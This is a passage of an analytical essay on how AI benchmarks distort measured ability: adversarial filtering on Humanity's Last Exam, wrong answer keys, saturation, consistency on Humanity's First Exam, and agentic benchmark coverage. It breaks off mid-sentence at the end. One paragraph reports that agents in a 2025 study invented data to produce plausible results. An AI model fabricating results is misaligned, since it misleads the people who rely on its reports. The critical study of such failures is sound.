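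Even the rebounded score underestimates the model's ability on the candidate questions, falling 17 points below its 50% average. The formula for selection bias gives the same shortfall, since the covariance of *p* and 1 − *p* is −1/12, and dividing it by the mean of 1 − *p*, which is 1/2, gives −1/6.

How far a score rebounds on retesting depends on how consistently the model answers each question. If every *p* is either 0 or 1, the model fails the same questions every time and its score stays at zero. If every *p* is 0.5, the filter removes about half the questions at random and the score returns to about 50%.

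### How much of HLE's rise is rebound

The most important difference between HLE and the simple case is that each question was screened against four or six models instead of one. Suppose again that *p* is spread evenly, and that all the models find the same questions hard, so they share one value of *p* for each question. The expected score after *k* failures is then 1/(*k* + 2), or 17% for four models and 12.5% for six. At the other extreme, if the models' strengths are unrelated, the other models' failures don't affect a given model's expected score, which stays at 33%.

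The actual rebound was smaller than any of these figures. When Phan and colleagues retested four of the screening models on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. In Scale AI's results, a fifth screening model, o1-mini, answered 4.1% of the text-only questions correctly.

So *p* can't have been spread evenly. The contributors tried to write questions far beyond the models, and the models probably had almost no chance on most of the questions that survived. Most models in the retest also ran at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. o1 doesn't allow that setting, and it had the largest rebound of the four models, though it was also the strongest.

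About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and the screening rules allowed one model to answer each of these correctly, so the average screening model might have started at around 4% instead of zero. Some of the 2.7% to 8.0% may therefore not be rebound. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn up to 4.8% of the marks. GPT-4o scored less than that on the entire exam, presumably because the screening favoured questions whose wrong options attracted these particular models.

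Second attempts by contributors would have the opposite effect. The organisers encouraged contributors to alter a question, for example by adding answer options, if a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A question that a model usually solves can get through this way if its author tries often enough.

Rebound can account for at most 8 points for the screening models that were retested. Phan and colleagues caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress, and an analyst should treat a move from 3% to 8% with that caution. Rebound alone would not explain the rise to 61.4%, which is nearly twice what even the evenly spread case would produce.

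Later models have an advantage over the screening models, because nobody used their answers to remove questions. A new model with the same overall ability but different strengths might therefore score higher. In early 2025 this advantage seems to have been small. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were not used in the screening, scored 3.0% and 6.6%, within the range of the models that were. On text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%.

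o3-mini was the exception, at 13.4%. It beat o1 by 18.6% to 7.4% in maths and by 15.3% to 6.9% in physics, but lost to it in the humanities by 5.2% to 8.8%. If o3-mini had benefited only from not being used to screen the questions, its gains should have been more even across subjects, so this looks like a real difference in skill.

Guessing on multiple-choice questions can't explain the current scores either. Even if Claude Opus 5.5 got every multiple-choice question right, it would still have to solve about 49% of the exact-answer questions to reach 61.4%. Training on the test questions is harder to rule out, because all 2,500 are public. The organisers keep a private set partly to detect models trained on the public one, but Scale Labs does not report scores on it. Most of the gain is still likely real, and rebound is a minor part of it.

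### Low scores, fast progress and overconfidence

The more serious distortion in HLE is of the models' level of ability. Of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question, about 57,000 failed because the models answered too well. Many of those questions must have been easy or near-copies of each other, so the figures don't show that the models knew 80% of expert knowledge. But a policymaker who hears that o1 scored 8% on a broad expert exam will not guess that the organisers had first removed the questions it could answer.

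A typical headline from January 2026 is *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). The exam has no pass mark, and it covers more than a hundred subjects, from classical ballet to quantum mechanics, so almost any human expert would also score low.

Some papers even present low scores as a merit of the benchmark. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of economically valuable work, supports its claim to be "a true frontier-level benchmark" by reporting that the best model scores just 12%. GDPx deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance, so a benefits office could learn very little from that score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) even selected for surprising failures on elementary questions.

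The second distortion is that early progress looks too fast. In the evenly spread case, suppose a new model halves the chance of failure on every question. The average score across all candidate questions rises from 50% to 75%. On the filtered questions, the old model would score 33% on a retest and the new one 67%. A chart that starts from the score at selection will show a rise from 0% to 67%, so a 25-point improvement will look like a 67-point one. Half of that rise is rebound, and the other half is real but larger than the improvement over the whole domain, because the old model fails more often on the filtered questions.

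HLE's organisers avoided the worst of this by publishing retest scores from the start, so the official trend begins after the rebound. If a new benchmark's first score is exactly zero, an analyst should ask whether anyone has rerun the same model.

Filtering can also make models look overconfident. Phan and colleagues had models state their confidence in each answer, and found calibration errors (a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 73% or more for every model. They took this as a sign of hallucination. But a model that answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated. If a curator keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong and the model repeats its errors, it will score zero while still reporting 90% confidence. Some of the overconfidence on HLE is surely real, since a well-informed model should be less confident on obscure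 questions. But HLE can't measure how overconfident the same models are on ordinary questions.

### An older experiment with 18 filtering models

The choice of filtering model also matters. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) varied it systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the scores are outdated.

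They started with four existing datasets. In two, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two were multiple-choice tests of common sense. For each of 18 "adversary" models, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions. They then removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until there was little left to remove. Finally, they tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

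The filtered sets were much harder, and stronger adversaries generally made them harder still. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

The order of the models also changed with the adversary, especially on the two sentence datasets, where scores were so close that a few questions could move a model several places. Almost every model ranked lower when it was the adversary, and none ranked higher. Stronger models still tended to score higher on the common-sense datasets, so the rankings were unstable but not meaningless. On HLE, GPT-4o scored 0.3 points less than Grok 2, but this gap is not good evidence of a difference in ability because GPT-4o was a screening model and Grok 2 was not.

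Five annotators had judged each sentence pair, so the researchers could also check how much people agreed on the labels. The stronger the adversary, the less the annotators had agreed on the questions that remained. Some of those questions may have been difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. In each case, the comparison between models came to depend on the most contested labels.

HLE's contributors wrote new questions to defeat the models, which is closer to another part of the study, where Phang and colleagues examined two datasets that people had written to fool a particular model. They found much the same pattern, though they had evidence from only two of the target models. They suggested that combining several adversaries might reduce the penalty on any one model but would not resolve contested labels. HLE, with its four to six screening models, is a rough test of that prediction.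 As they expected, the penalty on the screening models looks small, but the answer key remains in dispute.

### Screening against one model does not stop the next

Filtering can also be used to remove questions that models answer for the wrong reasons. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. He showed models the four answer options without the question. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". A model that knows the civil code can recognise the legal phrase without seeing the question.

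Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38% of the time in this way, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov gave it eight attempts at each item, with the options in different orders, and dropped the items it got right five or more times. Haiku scored 20% on the remaining 8,128 items, slightly worse than chance.

GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still got 51.5% of the remaining items right without seeing the questions. Ovcharov then corrected for models' tendency to favour certain answer positions, such as always answering A. After this correction, four of the 18 models still scored well above chance, including GPT-5.6 (by 26.5 points) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (by 24). The other 14 were within about 3 points of chance. The filter did remove items that contained usable clues, since most models did far better on the rejected items, but stronger models could use clues that Haiku had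 missed.

Whether models can answer without seeing the question depends on how the options are written. In LEXam, a benchmark built from law exams, the options tested had the form "i and iii", referring to statements in the question. Models shown only these options did no better than chance.

A score on a "cleaned" benchmark may rise because newer models are better at spotting clues, and a briefing could then mislead policymakers by presenting the rise as better legal reasoning. HLE's multiple-choice questions could have a similar weakness, because they were screened only against models from 2024. A simple check is to run the newest model on the answer options without the questions.

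### Wrong answers in HLE

Filtering on failure tends to collect faulty questions, because a model that reasons correctly will nearly always be marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question to HLE had a wrong official answer, and that the models failed all of them. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, or 27%, would be faulty, and reviewers would have five minutes per question to find them.

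In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had answers that conflicted directly with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Only a handful of its atoms have ever existed, all made in laboratories, and theory predicts that it would be a solid rather than a gas. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail.

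The organisers then had several experts review a related subset, which also included health questions, and gave the original authors a chance to reply. They put the rate of expert disagreement at 18%. It would have been 25% if they had counted every question with at least one dissenting reviewer, so a good part of the gap with FutureHouse may come from different thresholds for calling a question disputed. Some of HLE's questions also draw on unpublished laboratory experience, which a critic working from the literature could not confirm. That is a fair defence of those questions, but outsiders then have to take the answers on trust.

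Two later checks covered more of the exam. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions for a study of AI oversight, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, and found that 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam, using outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers.

| Checked by | Questions covered | Result |
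|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | 29% conflict with published research |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% disputed after review and reply |
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of 200 from the exam | 15.4% disputed |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 multi-step physics questions | 16% wrong or unphysical |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

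The last row looks worse than it is, because Zhai and colleagues count a question as revised even if only the written explanation was faulty, which doesn't affect a model's score. They also classed questions as uncertain when they lacked the expertise to settle them. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. The team works at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and used AI models to help find and repair errors, so some corrections may have moved the answer key towards answers that models tend to give. Still, the overall gain is about as large as o1's entire score at launch.

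Errors in the official answers therefore lower HLE scores further, in addition to the filter's effect. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong and a model never matches a wrong one by accident, its score can't exceed about 85%. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 61.4% would then mean that it answered about 73% of the sound questions correctly. The 73% is a rough upper estimate, because a disputed answer isn't always wrong.

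The organisers have been correcting the exam in a separate version, HLE-Rolling. According to Scale Labs, they also replaced some easy questions in the September 2026 edition with harder ones from the held-out set, so a model could score lower on that edition than on the original exam even though the answer key is more reliable. Artificial Analysis has moved the full HLE to its list of legacy tests and now uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A trend line that combines scores from these versions will reflect changes in the questions as well as changes in the models.

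## Deciding whether to drop benchmarks that models have mastered

Curators who prefer hard benchmarks usually drop those that have become easy. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical life cycle in which researchers publish a benchmark on which models score below 50%, scores climb until they level off at around 90% to 95%, and the field moves on to a harder benchmark.

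Dropping an easy benchmark saves money and removes a comparison that no longer separates the best models. But a curator who keeps doing it can make progress look like decline. Suppose a model scores 96%, 80%, 60% and 20% on four benchmarks, for an average of 64%. A year later its successor scores 98%, 95%, 80% and 45%. The curator replaces the two easiest benchmarks with new ones, on which the successor scores 20% and 15%. The reported average falls to 40%, although the successor scored higher on all four original benchmarks.

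### What disappears with an old benchmark

Near-perfect scores are the most useful to the benefits office because they show which tasks a model can do without anyone checking its work. A set of only hard benchmarks leaves those tasks out.

Old benchmarks also show when a new model is worse than its predecessor. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini beat the larger o1 on Humanity's Last Exam. But o3-mini made 35 errors on 164 reading questions that Vendrow and colleagues had taken from an older benchmark and checked by hand. The model it replaced, o1-mini, made 9 errors on the same questions. An analyst who had stopped tracking reading comprehension because they considered it solved would have seen only the gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

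Software developers guard against this with regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one did. According to a summary by Tessl, a software company, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that once a model passes nearly all of a capability test, the test should "graduate" to the regression suite, where the target is close to 100%. In a course for developers, Anthropic also advises teams to write a new test after every incident in live use and keep it permanently.

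Rare errors matter most in large-scale use. Across a million benefit claims, a model that is right 99% of the time makes 10,000 mistakes, and one that is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000. A benchmark full of easy questions is a good place to look for such errors. Vendrow and colleagues read the few remaining failures on simple tasks and found that an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a number that was already whole. In one problem, a school with 67 classrooms of 66 students needed buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated 737 buses, then added one because there can't be a fraction of a bus. When the researchers wrote similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time.

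### Mastery, faulty questions and familiarity

If scores level off at 95%, the models may still be making real mistakes on the other 5%, or the official answers may be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues tried to find out which by cleaning samples of 15 older benchmarks. They gave every question to several models, inspected those that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

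On SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, 77% of the models' apparent errors came from faulty questions. On GSM8K it was 48%, and the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 on 300 questions to 5.2 on the 274 left after the faulty ones were removed. On the Winograd sentences, which test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, it was only 10%. Benchmarks on which scores have levelled off at the same point can therefore differ widely in how many of the remaining errors are real. The cleaned scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers never inspected questions that every model got "right", and the answer key may be wrong for some of those too.

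SWE-bench Verified had a similar ceiling. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 82 or so of the 500 tasks, so a model that solved every problem correctly could be sure of scoring only about 84%. The best model was therefore much closer to the ceiling than its score of 80.9% suggests.

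Scores can also be too high if models have seen the questions before. OpenAI gave this as its other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. For MMLU, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that 13.8% of the questions had leaked, by a conservative test, and that rewording questions lowered the scores of six models by an average of 7 points, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. A model that has mastered a subject should lose little when the phrasing changes, although some of the drop could come from rewordings that made a question harder.

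None of these causes is visible in the scores alone. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and also near the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are merely close, they call the benchmark stagnated. To measure saturation in 60 text benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance might produce:

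saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the difference

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores. The index is 1 when they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated the standard error as if a benchmark with *n* questions had only √*n* questions. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the researchers count as high saturation.

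However, the index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. On a 500-question benchmark, it is 0.80 when the top five models score between 97% and 99%, and 0.96 when they score between 10% and 12%. Akhtar and colleagues warn against treating a benchmark with such low scores as solved, and a curator who dropped every benchmark with an index above 0.7 would remove it along with the ones models have mastered.

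### One success or success every time

Two measures separate what a model can do from what it does consistently. Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in *k* tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all of them. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

A model that is right 97% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in four tries. It has an 88.5% chance of succeeding in all four, and about a 61% chance in all sixteen if it tries sixteen times.

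Repeated tries at the same question are often not independent. One model might have a 3% chance of failing any question each time it tries, while another always fails the same three questions in every hundred. Both average 97%, but if they try each question sixteen times, the first model gets about 61% of the questions right every time and the second gets 97%. An office could learn to send the questions the second model fails to a person, but it couldn't predict when the first model would fail.

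### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam (HFE) on 24 November 2026 to measure this kind of consistency. Of its 544 elementary prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

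The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a "seed" prompt and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic. The main measure, family pass^4, is the share of families for which a model answers all four prompts correctly in all four tries, so one wrong answer out of sixteen fails the whole family. The researchers collected six answers to each prompt, and the published scores don't correspond to whole numbers of families, so the researchers probably averaged over the possible ways to choose four answers from the six.

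Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without web search or code execution. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires at least one success in four tries, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter family pass^4.

| Model | Family pass^4 |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), the highest | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 80.5% |
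| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 73.7% |
| Lowest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

The exam has only 136 families, so the top score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and small differences in rank mean little. Google's best model came third, behind two from OpenAI, so it is less likely that Google designed the exam to favor its own products.

The drop from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than it would be if errors were random, since sixteen independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 61% of the time. The top models' errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families, where they tend to recur.

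Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of models' wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Misjudging a position, direction or path caused 31%, and miscounting objects caused 23%, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Part of the reason is that 58% of the exam's prompts include an image, but the figures still imply that models failed image prompts at least about twice as often as text prompts. More time to reason also helped models much less with images than with text.

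### Why HFE scores are not everyday error rates

Although HFE's questions are easy for people, its designers also screened for ones that models sometimes get wrong. They gave each candidate seed four times to each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A seed could enter the exam only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong.

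This is a much milder filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, but it still removes most of what models do well. If every model has a 10% chance of getting a question wrong, the question has an 88% chance of surviving the filter. If the chance of an error is 0.1%, the question has only a 2% chance of surviving.

Suppose an office has 10,000 kinds of simple question. Models get 9,500 of them wrong 0.1% of the time and the other 500 wrong 10% of the time, for an average error rate of about 0.6%. Filtering leaves about 188 of the easier questions and 439 of the harder ones, with an average error rate of 7%. The models are no worse, but the test now makes them look about twelve times as error-prone. Scores will also recover a little on retesting.

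Reviewers then kept only seeds that were simple, were relatable to non-experts, and had what Kelly and colleagues call "Shock Value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a model known for handling much harder tasks. The designers had started from AI mistakes that people shared widely on X and Reddit. Misreading a date on a claim form could do more harm than miscounting steaming mugs, but it is less likely to go viral.

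HFE is good evidence that strong models still fail inconsistently on some elementary tasks, and it allows comparisons between models on those tasks. It can't measure how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary office work, because its tasks aren't a sample of that work.

Press coverage has already blurred this distinction. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, failed 2.2% of single tries and missed at least one of the sixteen answers in 7.6% of families. Faisal's article uses the second figure to report that the best model fails "nearly 8% of the time". Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, applies the same figure to people checking a tax calculation or summarising a contract clause, tasks the exam was not designed to represent.

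The comparison with people is also easy to misread. At least three of four human raters had to answer each final seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The top five models did better than that on a single try, though they were tested on the full set of prompts. Policymakers can't fairly compare the raters' 90.8% with a model's family pass^4, because the raters didn't have to give sixteen correct answers in a row.

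Google keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. Secrecy may not keep the exam useful for long. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of their 60 were private. Google is also running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong. If the winning entries shape the next edition, scores could fall without any model getting worse.

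### Elementary perception beyond HFE

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between models and people. Their ActiveVision benchmark, published in July 2026, has 85 items covering 17 kinds of visual task. Examples include counting the closed loops in a tangle of rope, following a chain of arrows to its end, and counting the shapes that match a template. Such tasks require looking at the picture repeatedly, because a short description of it leaves out details needed for the answer.

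Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6% (nine of 85 items) and got every item wrong in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Coding agents that could write programs to analyse the images scored higher, from 24.7% to 50.6%, but often did not detect when their programs had misread an image.

The researchers used an image generator to turn exact diagrams into realistic scenes, which could have introduced errors. The high human scores suggest that nearly all the answers remained correct. The bigger limitations are that the researchers designed the tasks to find a weakness and included only five items of each kind. The tested models are also older than the top-scoring models on HFE.

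The models did poorly on ActiveVision when some popular vision benchmarks were close to saturation. A curator who had dropped those benchmarks because "vision is solved" would have been wrong about vision, even if the models had mastered the benchmarks. But a briefing that cited only ActiveVision would be just as misleading. Even if all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on HFE were on image prompts, it still answered at least 96% of those prompts correctly on a single try.

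Text questions designed to expose gaps in common sense have been less durable. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on nine people. Its creators have crossed out the statement on its website that people outperformed every tested model.

### When to retire, sample or keep a benchmark

The decision should depend on why scores have levelled off and what the policymaker wants to know. An analyst can start by reading the questions that the best models still get wrong, then reword a few dozen that they get right and test the models again.

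| What the analyst finds | What to do | Run for each new model |
|---|---|---|
| The best models' scores still differ by more than chance | Keep | Every question, once |
| Scores are close and low | Keep, but check for faulty questions | Every question, once |
| Scores are high, and the policy question is about reliability | Keep, after removing faulty questions | Every question, at least four times |
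| Scores are high and survive rewording, and the policy question is about typical work | Sample | The same 200 questions, once |
| Faulty or leaked questions dominate the result, and repair would cost too much | Retire | None |

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to set criteria for revision and retirement in advance. Curators should do the same, since otherwise they may be tempted to drop whichever benchmark contradicts their account. When they retire a benchmark, they should publish its last scores and the reason for dropping it, so readers don't assume that models lack the ability it tested.

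A sample of 200 questions is enough to catch a serious decline. If a model's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, the expected number of failures rises from 4 to 20. A fall from 98% to 97% adds only two, which could easily be chance. Ruling out rare errors takes a much larger test. To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate on some kind of task is below 0.1%, an analyst needs the model to answer about 3,000 questions of that kind without a failure.

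Vendrow and colleagues' 15 cleaned sets, which contain 3,000 questions in total, give an idea of the running cost. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and a model costs $25 per million tokens, one full run costs $75 and four runs cost $300. Long reasoning could multiply that by ten. HFE's six answers to each of 544 prompts would cost about $82 per model at the same rate. Staff time is likely to cost more than computing. If a model fails 2% of the 3,000 questions, staff have 60 failures to read, which takes ten hours at ten minutes each.

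## Choosing agentic benchmarks over question-and-answer tests

AI agents now edit code, fill in web forms and search company files. A question-and-answer test can show that a model has the knowledge for such a job, but the job may take a hundred steps, and mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will finish a hundred-step job only 37% of the time. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes may do far better, but a test made up of separate questions can't distinguish between the two models.

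Some risks also appear only in long tasks, so agentic tests suit the security minister. Written questions about each stage of a network break-in don't test whether a model can combine the stages into a complete attack.

But a curator who keeps only agentic tests loses evidence that is available nowhere else. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) favour agentic tests because they are closer to how people will use AI systems, but note that many fields missing from agent benchmarks already have plenty of older tests covering small pieces of the work. In law, for example, several benchmarks consist of exam questions, but few have an agent handle a case.

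### What a task needs to become an agentic test

An agentic benchmark needs a copy of the working environment, an automatic way to score the result, and a clear end point. Fixing a software bug meets all three conditions easily. Designers can copy the code onto an isolated computer, the project's own tests score the repair, and the task ends when those tests pass.

A disputed benefit claim is harder to turn into an agentic benchmark than a coding task. The designers would have to simulate a claimant who forgets documents and misunderstands letters. Two experienced officers may disagree about the right decision, and an appeal may overturn it months later. Such a test is possible, but it would cost much more than another coding benchmark and its scores would be easier to dispute.

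Tasks with automatic scoring are also easier to train on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and maths because software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The tasks easiest to turn into agentic tests are therefore often the ones models do best.

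The large share of computing tasks in agentic benchmarks raises scores, whereas selecting tasks that models fail lowers them. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of computing tasks and 40% of all others. It scores 72% on an agentic set in which four-fifths of the tasks are computing. If computing made up 7.6% of the tasks, matching its share of US employment, the model would score 43%.

### Forty-three agent benchmarks and the US labour market

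Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford measured how much agent benchmarks differ from the work people do. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. Each benchmark had to place the model in an interactive environment, such as a browser or desktop, and include at least some tasks that resemble real work.

The researchers based the comparison on O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations. From it they built two lists. One sorts work by field, dividing 23 job families into occupations and then into tasks. The other sorts it by activity, which they call a skill, and has 41 entries such as "getting information" and "working with computers".

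To save money, the researchers had GPT-5 label a sample of 10,288 benchmark tasks, drawing small batches from the larger benchmarks until new batches added little coverage. For each task, GPT-5 picked every matching entry on the list of fields and the list of activities. It found a valid field for 91.2% of the sampled tasks and a valid activity for 95.5%.

People then checked some of the labels. The main text describes two annotators and 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% for fields and 89.3% for activities. The appendix describes three graduate students and 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The accounts don't match, but both put agreement at around 90%. The annotators were judging existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

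#### Where the tasks are

The tasks are overwhelmingly in computer and mathematical work, mostly programming. Three other fields that rely heavily on computers receive very little attention:

| Field | Share of benchmark examples | Approximate number | Share of the field's tasks that are digital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Management | 1.4% | 270 | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 130 | 71% |
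| Legal | 0.3% | 60 | 70% |

The shares are out of 19,179 examples. This is more than the number of sampled tasks, apparently because a task counts once for each field it touches. Labelling errors could greatly change the smallest figures. If GPT-5 had missed a legal element in 1% of the examples, the true legal share would be about four times as high, though still tiny.

The digital shares are rougher than they look, because another AI model had to label each occupational task either digital or physical from a short description. Settling a quarrel between two employees is neither, so a digital share of 88% for managers doesn't mean that an agent with a computer could do 88% of their work.

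The result also depends partly on how Wang and colleagues sampled tasks. Three benchmarks, which cover simulated office software, online shopping and synthetic collaboration, account for more than two-thirds of the 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues took only 300 tasks from each of the first two and 860 from the third. If they had counted every task equally, shopping would have looked much more important. Their sampling gives a fairer picture of what benchmark designers work on.

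Getting information and working with computers dominate the other list. Weighted by their importance in each job, they represent 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment, respectively. The paper gives their combined share as "less than 5%", though its own figures add up to 5.5%. Either total is weaker evidence of imbalance than it seems. If the shares of all 41 activities add up to 100%, the average is 2.4%, so almost any two would represent about 5% of employment. The stronger evidence is that benchmarks concentrate on these two while hardly covering the group of activities that involve dealing with other people.

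#### Why high coverage can hide a lack of balance

Together the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). Coverage of activities is higher because the same activities recur across occupations. An agent that fixes a bug in a payroll program is working in only one or two job families, but it may have to get information, analyse data, make a decision and use a computer. O\*NET's activities also rarely specify whether the work is physical, so a benchmark that only tests how a programmer gets information from a screen still covers the activity a nurse performs when getting information from a patient.

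Coverage counts a category as soon as one task tests it. A set with 991 programming tasks and one task from each of nine other fields covers all ten fields, but its average is almost entirely a programming score. In Wang and colleagues' sample, legal work counts as covered with about 60 examples. The claim that a benchmark set "covers 85% of work skills" could be accurate and still leave a minister badly misinformed, so the analyst should also give each category's share of the tasks.

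Tasks outside computing, business and office work are also short. Wang and colleagues broke records of agents' work into steps and found that most tasks in the other fields had six or fewer. The main reason to prefer agentic tests is that they show how agents perform on long tasks, but the existing tests in those fields mostly don't show this.

### Whether software skill carries over

A defender of coding benchmarks can reply that progress in programming may predict progress elsewhere, because software is useful in every field and an agent that writes programs can also reconcile accounts, sort documents and draw charts. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument but think general programming tests miss the details of other kinds of work.

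An earlier study with the same lead researcher supports both sides. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design to 48 human workers and four agent set-ups. The agents wrote programs for essentially everything, including logo design, which the human workers did by eye. The agents finished at least 88% faster and cost over 90% less, but their work was worse. They also sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result, for example when they couldn't read a file.

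The agents therefore used their programming skill in other fields, but that skill didn't guarantee good work there. These were 2025 systems, some running on GPT-4o, and current models would surely do better. The study is still a useful warning that a fast, finished-looking result in an unfamiliar field needs its own test.

In November 2026, METR tested models on work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are close to AI research, so they give little direct evidence about law or management, but they show that strong coding models can lag on work without a checkable answer.

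### When employment is the wrong yardstick

Wang and colleagues compare benchmarks with employment and wages, which suits a labour ministry, but a security minister should not weight tasks by employment or wages. In a set of 1,000 tasks allocated in proportion to US employment, all computer and mathematical work would get 76 tasks, and hacking would get a small fraction of those. No occupation consists of making biological weapons or helping a model escape human control, so the set would include no tasks for those risks.

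The concentration on software is much less of a problem for that minister, because cyberattacks are software work, and so is most of what an agent would do to copy itself or speed up AI research. But an attacker may find it easier to deceive an employee than to break a program, and agent benchmarks have few tasks that involve other people.

US employment is also a poor guide to other countries. An analyst in Kampala would want weights from Uganda's labour force, where a far larger share of workers farm.

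### METR's time horizon

The agentic measure that policymakers are most likely to see is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The UK ministers' letter used the same kind of unit to describe the doubling of cyber task lengths. According to the newsletter article *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart of time horizons is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

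METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For most tasks it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simple form, the curve is

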